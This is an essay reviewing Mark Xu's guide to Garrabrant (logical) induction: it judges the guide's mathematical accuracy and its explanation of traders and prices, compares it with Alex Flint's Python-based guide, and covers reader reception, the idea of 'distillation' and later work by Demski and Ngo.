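Both Solomonoff induction and Garrabrant's algorithm combine a huge number of experts and reduce the influence of those that do badly. Solomonoff induction uses programs as experts and takes a weighted average of their predictions. Xu writes that Garrabrant's algorithm similarly predicts "a weighted average of what each remaining expert predicts".

This is wrong. The algorithm averages the traders' *orders*, then looks for prices at which the combined order earns almost nothing. The mistake also conflicts with Xu's next section, which correctly explains that traders do not have to predict anything. A trader that only compares a statement with its double negation, for example, has no opinion to average. Even when traders do have opinions, the price need not be their average. The 70-cent trader behaves as if the probability were 0.7 and the constant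 buyer as if it were 1, so with weights of 1/2 and 1/4 their average is 0.8, but the algorithm's price was about 87 cents. If the 70-cent trader kept the same opinion and weight but placed orders ten times as large, the price would be about 72 cents.

Xu explains much better why small experts are useful. In Solomonoff induction, each program has to predict everything, from the motion of the moon to the fall of an apple. A trader in Garrabrant induction can specialise in one kind of mistake, such as prices for a statement and its negation that add up to less than $1, and correct it without knowing what the statement is about. Together, many such traders can produce prices that satisfy far more relationships between statements than any one of them tracks.

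Xu leaves out the paper's stronger support for the comparison. When the statements describe a stream of observations that the axioms don't constrain, the limiting prices give every finite string of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it, but the reverse is not true. Logical inductors, unlike Solomonoff's method, also give a positive probability to the set of all consistent ways of completing the axioms of arithmetic.

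One reader objected to the guide's opening note on naming, where Xu contrasts Solomonoff's uncomputable algorithm with Garrabrant's computable one, and pointed out that both methods have computable and uncomputable versions. Solomonoff induction becomes computable if you limit the complexity of its programs, and Garrabrant induction becomes uncomputable if you remove the limit on its traders. Someone else asked whether unlimited traders would make the theory trivial, since a trader that knew every answer would force all the prices to their final values at once. The first reader replied that even such a trader would only move the prices there over time, because the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

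The objection is fair. Xu's contrast is true of the two original algorithms, but it suggests that computability is the main difference between the methods. Xu's own section on small experts describes a more important one. The same reader thought Xu should have mentioned *defensive forecasting* as a forerunner. In that method, a forecaster examines an opponent's continuous betting rule and chooses a probability at which the rule cannot win money. Garrabrant's algorithm sets prices in a very similar way, and newcomers would benefit from knowing that the idea had a history.

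### What the algorithm cannot do

Xu relays two of the paper's four open problems. One is that the algorithm cannot direct its own computation. A person who wants to know tomorrow's weather in New York can concentrate on that question, but there is no obvious way to make the algorithm do so. The statements it prices on a given day depend on which traders it has reached in its list, and the order of the list is arbitrary. The guide and the paper both suggest, as speculation, that a larger system might query a logical inductor and decide when to train it further.

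The other problem is reasoning from false mathematics. A mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might have said that some elliptic curves would not be modular. That is a sensible answer, even though the theorem is true and, in logic, anything follows from a falsehood. The usual way to find the probability of A supposing B is to divide Pr(A and B) by Pr(B). If B is refutable, a logical inductor's probability for it approaches 0, so in the limit this means dividing 0 by 0. Xu concludes that there is no formal guarantee that the answers will be sensible.

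A commenter suggested using the prices from earlier days, when they might still be above 0. Someone replied that they would be surprised if this worked. Garrabrant and colleagues think the early prices may well be reasonable if the refutation takes a long time to appear, but they have no proof. The criterion doesn't help either, because adding a false supposition to the deductive process eventually produces a contradiction, which leaves no plausible worlds. There are then no worlds in which a trader could make money, so any prices would satisfy the criterion.

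The problem matters for programs that make decisions. To choose between three actions, a program has to work out what would happen if it took each one. If the program is deterministic, its output is a mathematical fact, so for at least two of the actions, it has to suppose something false.

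## How readers received the guide and whether it is a model distillation

In March 2026, the guide had 152 points and 20 comments on LessWrong and was listed first on the site's index page for logical induction. A list of Xu's posts showed it with 156 points the following month. These are good scores for the subject. In March, Demski's *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* had 92 points and a link to the Computerphile video had 44, although Demski's later essay *Radical Probabilism* had 190. The index page isn't sorted by score or date, and its order probably reflects users' votes on each post's relevance. The guide's position may matter more than its score, because anyone who looks up logical induction on LessWrong sees it first.

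Points measure approval, and readers can approve of an explanation that has misled them. The guide received its points over almost five years while describing two trades backwards, and nobody in the comments seems to have noticed either error. LessWrong also gives more weight to votes from established users, so 152 points does not mean 152 people voted for the guide. The number of comments doesn't measure understanding any better. The longest exchange was about whether the criterion should accept constant prices, which is a question about the paper rather than the guide's explanation.

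One commenter already had "a decent understanding of the criterion" but had never grasped the overall shape of the algorithm because continuity and similar details confused them. Xu's guide leaves out most of those details, which helped this reader understand the idea behind the construction much more clearly. The same reader apparently also found the mistake in the passage on non-dogmatism. Their comment is the best evidence that the guide works, but they already knew half the theory and could correct the mathematics. Xu was writing for people with little mathematical training, and no commenter reports having learned the theory from the guide alone.

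Another reader got stuck on Xu's claim that you could replace the efficient traders with those that a neural network of one billion parameters can represent, but that the result would not work as well. The reader asked why, and someone answered that every such network runs in polynomial time, so the efficient traders already include them all, while some functions are beyond any network of that size. The guide doesn't give this reason.

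### Flint's guide for software engineers

Eighteen months after Xu's guide appeared, Alex Flint posted *Logical induction for software engineers*. LessWrong estimates its reading time at 27 minutes, compared with 24 for Xu's guide. In the March 2026 listing, Flint's post had 163 points, 8 comments and one review. Xu's guide had no reviews, which LessWrong users write during an annual reassessment of older posts. Flint had been working on the explanation before Xu's appeared. A forum notice titled *Alex Flint on “A software engineer’s perspective on logical induction”* advertised a short talk for 18 April 2021. The recording failed to capture the sound.

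Flint implements the whole algorithm in Python and gives each concept a type signature, a line stating its inputs and outputs. A logical inductor, for example, takes statements one at a time and returns a list of statements with their probabilities. Tables match Flint's terms to the paper's. Where Xu calls trading strategies "particularly nice" functions, Flint lists the six operations that traders can use to build them. Flint also explains the budgets that Xu leaves out and why the algorithm needs them.

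Flint tells readers that a logical inductor's limiting prices fail the criterion, a point that came up only in the comments on Xu's guide. The post also gives the algorithm's running time as at least triply exponential in the number of statements, even before counting the search through possible traders.

Xu's guide better explains why anyone should want a reasoner like this. Flint lists nine properties of logical inductors, with a sentence or two on each and the theorem numbers, but doesn't argue for any of them. Xu argues for a property by describing a trader who would profit if it failed. These arguments contain most of the guide's mistakes, but a newcomer can see from them how one condition can have so many consequences.

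A commenter on Flint's post called it "(for the most part) accurate" and said it demonstrated understanding of the theory. Flint's reply, "Thanks Scott", suggests that the commenter was Scott Garrabrant, an author of the paper. Xu's guide seems to have no similar public endorsement from any of the paper's authors, but they may never have read it closely.

Flint's post has mistakes too. In one worked example, a trader spends $4.20 on six shares, so it could lose $4.20 or gain $1.80. Flint correctly states these amounts and then, two sentences later, gives the minimum value of the holdings as $4.20 and the maximum as −$1.80. In another, Flint describes a trader that buys one share when the price is below 80 cents and nothing when it is above. The formula that the program prints is

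order = min(1, max(−1, 8 − 10p))

At a price of 90 cents this gives −1, so the trader sells a share. Readers can easily find the difference by checking the formula. If Xu had written the trader for convergence as a program, running it once would have exposed the reversed trades.

The two guides work well together. One reader of Flint's post wasn't sure whether traders could see earlier prices or only earlier observations, and learned from Xu's guide that they can see earlier prices.

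### Wentworth's praise for Xu

The case for Xu as a model distiller rests largely on *Call For Distillers*, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth posted in April 2022. Wentworth thought that many technical alignment researchers were bad or mediocre at explaining their results, and that even the good explainers spent a lot of time on it. Wentworth had recently needed about two months to turn some rough mathematics into a readable post, and didn't think the post was especially good. Wentworth proposed that other people specialise in working out what a piece of mathematics means intuitively and why it is interesting.

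Wentworth described two such roles. An *independent distiller* chooses published research and explains it. The scarce skills for this role are inventing new examples and finding the simple story behind the mathematics. Wentworth's example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment. An *adjunct distiller* works with a particular researcher or team and writes up their ideas, and the hard part is finding someone to work with. Wentworth's example was Mark Xu, who had worked with the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano and written "decent distillations of some of their thoughts".

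This praise doesn't cover the guide. Wentworth doesn't mention it, and neither Hubinger nor Christiano wrote *Logical Induction*. The guide is closer to independent distillation, since Xu was explaining a paper that had been public for almost five years, and the credits on LessWrong name an editor and an illustrator but none of the paper's authors. An adjunct distiller can ask the researcher to read a draft, and any of the paper's five authors would probably have caught the guide's mistake of having a trader buy high and sell low.

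In May 2026, LessWrong's index page on distillation listed three other posts by Xu but not this one. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains an argument of Christiano's, *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* deals with a problem that Hubinger and colleagues had named, and *TAPs for Tutoring* is about teaching. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* had 181 points and three reviews, so it is probably better known as a distillation than the guide. The guide's absence is weak evidence, because users add posts to these pages by hand and Flint's post is also missing.

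Recommendations of the guide by name are hard to find. The clearest trace of it outside the forums is an audio version from The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads forum posts aloud with text-to-speech software. Teachers may well recommend the guide in course materials that search engines don't reach, so finding few recommendations doesn't show that few people use it. But nobody seems to have publicly proposed it as a model for other distillers.

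Wentworth believed that Xu wrote distillations in order to do technical research later, and called this "a pretty good strategy". The dates are consistent with this, since Xu posted the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, in December 2021, six months after the guide. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023), Xu also discussed how to formalise heuristic mathematical reasoning, which is close to the guide's subject. But one career can't show that distillation causes success in research, and Xu's work with Christiano is a more obvious explanation for Xu joining Christiano's organisation than an essay on somebody else's paper.

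### The guide against a contest's criteria

Wentworth's post inspired a contest for students at the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities, with prizes of up to $2,500. The organiser, a forum user called Aris, announced it in *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022) with six scoring criteria: depth of understanding, clarity of presentation, rigour, concision, originality of insight, and accessibility. The guide was already a year old and wasn't an entry, but these criteria are a reasonable way to judge it.

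The guide shows an uneven depth of understanding. Xu explains very well why a reasoner should consider worlds that are only plausible, and gets the structure of the main proof right. But the trader in the argument for timely learning has unlimited possible losses, so its trading does not count as exploitation under the definition Xu has just given. The claim that the algorithm averages its traders' predictions also reads like a misunderstanding.

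Clarity is the guide's greatest strength. Xu introduces one idea at a time, illustrates most ideas with a concrete example, and tells readers where to find the exact version in the paper. The betting odds in the first example are the main exception to this clarity.

The guide is weakest on rigour. Several of its simplified arguments, including the one for convergence, don't work even as simplifications. Xu warns in footnotes that some steps are simplified, and a summary for beginners doesn't need full proofs, but the arguments it gives should still work.

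Xu does well to condense a paper of more than 125 pages into a 24-minute read. Readers lose little from some of the omissions, such as the exact list of operations that traders can use, but leaving out the budgets is a greater loss because the proof depends on them.

The guide is modestly original. Xu mostly follows the paper's order and arguments. The story of Alice and Bob would count as "a new example or new application of the research", which the contest organizers asked for. The discussion of why small experts are useful comes closest to a new insight.

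The guide gets harder to follow as it goes on. Readers need no mathematics to understand the boxes and coloured balls. But in a footnote to the later section on the algorithm, Xu expects the "astute reader" to notice that Brouwer's fixed point theorem is non-constructive (it proves a solution exists without showing how to find it), which few people without mathematical training would do.

A commenter on the contest announcement worried that someone could easily write distillations that "seem good but contain subtle misunderstandings", which people outside the field would struggle to catch. The organiser expected at least one judge to work full-time on alignment. Another commenter thought that someone with about 40 hours of reading on AI safety could judge understanding and rigour reasonably well. Two judges who worked in alignment scored each of the 48 entries, but the rubric that the organiser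 later described no longer included rigour. It included new scores for the judge's overall impression and for any unusual merit.

Xu's guide shows that the worry is justified, though only partly for the reason the commenter gave. Readers need to know the definition of exploitation well to see the gap in the argument for timely learning. The reversed trades are easier to spot, because anyone who tries two prices can see that the trader loses money. The readers who discussed that passage could clearly have done this, but they probably knew what Xu meant and didn't notice that the text said something else. A fluent explanation makes this more likely, so a distiller can't rely on even expert readers to find the mistakes.

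### Is "distillation" the right word?

Some readers think the name "distillation" encourages bad explanations. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that distillation in chemistry concentrates something by removing everything inessential. A dense proof with almost no English in it is already concentrated. A good explanation of it is usually longer, because it adds examples, diagrams and stories, and goes over the idea from several directions. The commenter preferred "pedagogy". Others replied that pedagogy also covers things like how long a lecture should run before a break, and suggested "explainer". One person defended the metaphor, saying that a distiller removes the jargon and leaves the main ideas.

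Xu's guide gives the objection some support. It is at its best where Xu slows down, as with the two statements about a digit of pi, which help a beginner reason about a short definition. The passage on how the algorithm combines traders is much more compressed, and it omits the step that makes the proof work. The guide also describes the reversed trades incorrectly, but compression doesn't explain that error, because a correct description would have taken the same number of words.

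### Later work on the theory

Researchers were still building on the theory in 2025 and 2026, but two recent examples don't mention Xu's guide by name. Both call the theory "Garrabrant induction", as Xu's title does, but this isn't evidence of the guide's influence. The Bayesian Investor Blog was already using the name on 14 September 2016, two days after MIRI announced the paper.

The first example is Demski's *Market Logic I* (November 2025). The prices of a logical inductor come to obey the ordinary laws of probability. Demski argues that this does not show that a good reasoner should obey them, because the logical induction paper assumes ordinary logic from the start. Its rules for plausible worlds already make a statement and its negation worth $1 together. Demski reports that Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every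 statement is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a statement and its negation need not add up to $1.

Demski then sketches a market with no logic built in, to see which logic the trading would produce. Suppose one certificate pays out if it rains tomorrow, and another pays out only if it rains tomorrow and the morning is cloudy. You should always be willing to swap the second for the first, since the first pays in every case where the second does. In Demski's sketch, safe swaps like this correspond to logical implication, and betting against a statement corresponds to negation. Xu's readers would recognise the market maker and the traders, but they would have no warning that the logic was open to question, because the guide treats the rules for "and", "or" and "not" as "basic logical facts".

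*Towards a formal scientific epistemology* (2026), by Richard Ngo, uses Garrabrant induction as a model of how science works. Ngo had earlier criticised Garrabrant induction for assigning probabilities to statements when scientists mostly build models, but he withdraws much of that criticism in this essay. He compares traders to scientific theories and their wealth to how true the theories are. Like a trader, a theory can specialise. One commenter gave the example that the law of conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium. Xu made the same point about small experts five years earlier.

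Ngo sees several gaps in the comparison. A trader earns money only from new evidence, while a scientific theory also gets some credit for explaining old results. Scientists improve a theory by patching it and keep most of the credit for its past successes, but the algorithm takes the next trader from a list. Wealth is also a poor measure of truth, because a trader could divide its money among many slightly different copies of itself, and each copy would be poorer but no less accurate.

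Another commenter objected that the paper's algorithm doesn't give traders wealth in Ngo's sense. It limits how much each trader can lose, but the order of the traders and the size of their shares in the firm are arbitrary, and the algorithm keeps computing every trader's trades however badly that trader has done. To judge this objection, you need to know how the budgets work, which you would have to learn from Flint's post or the paper.
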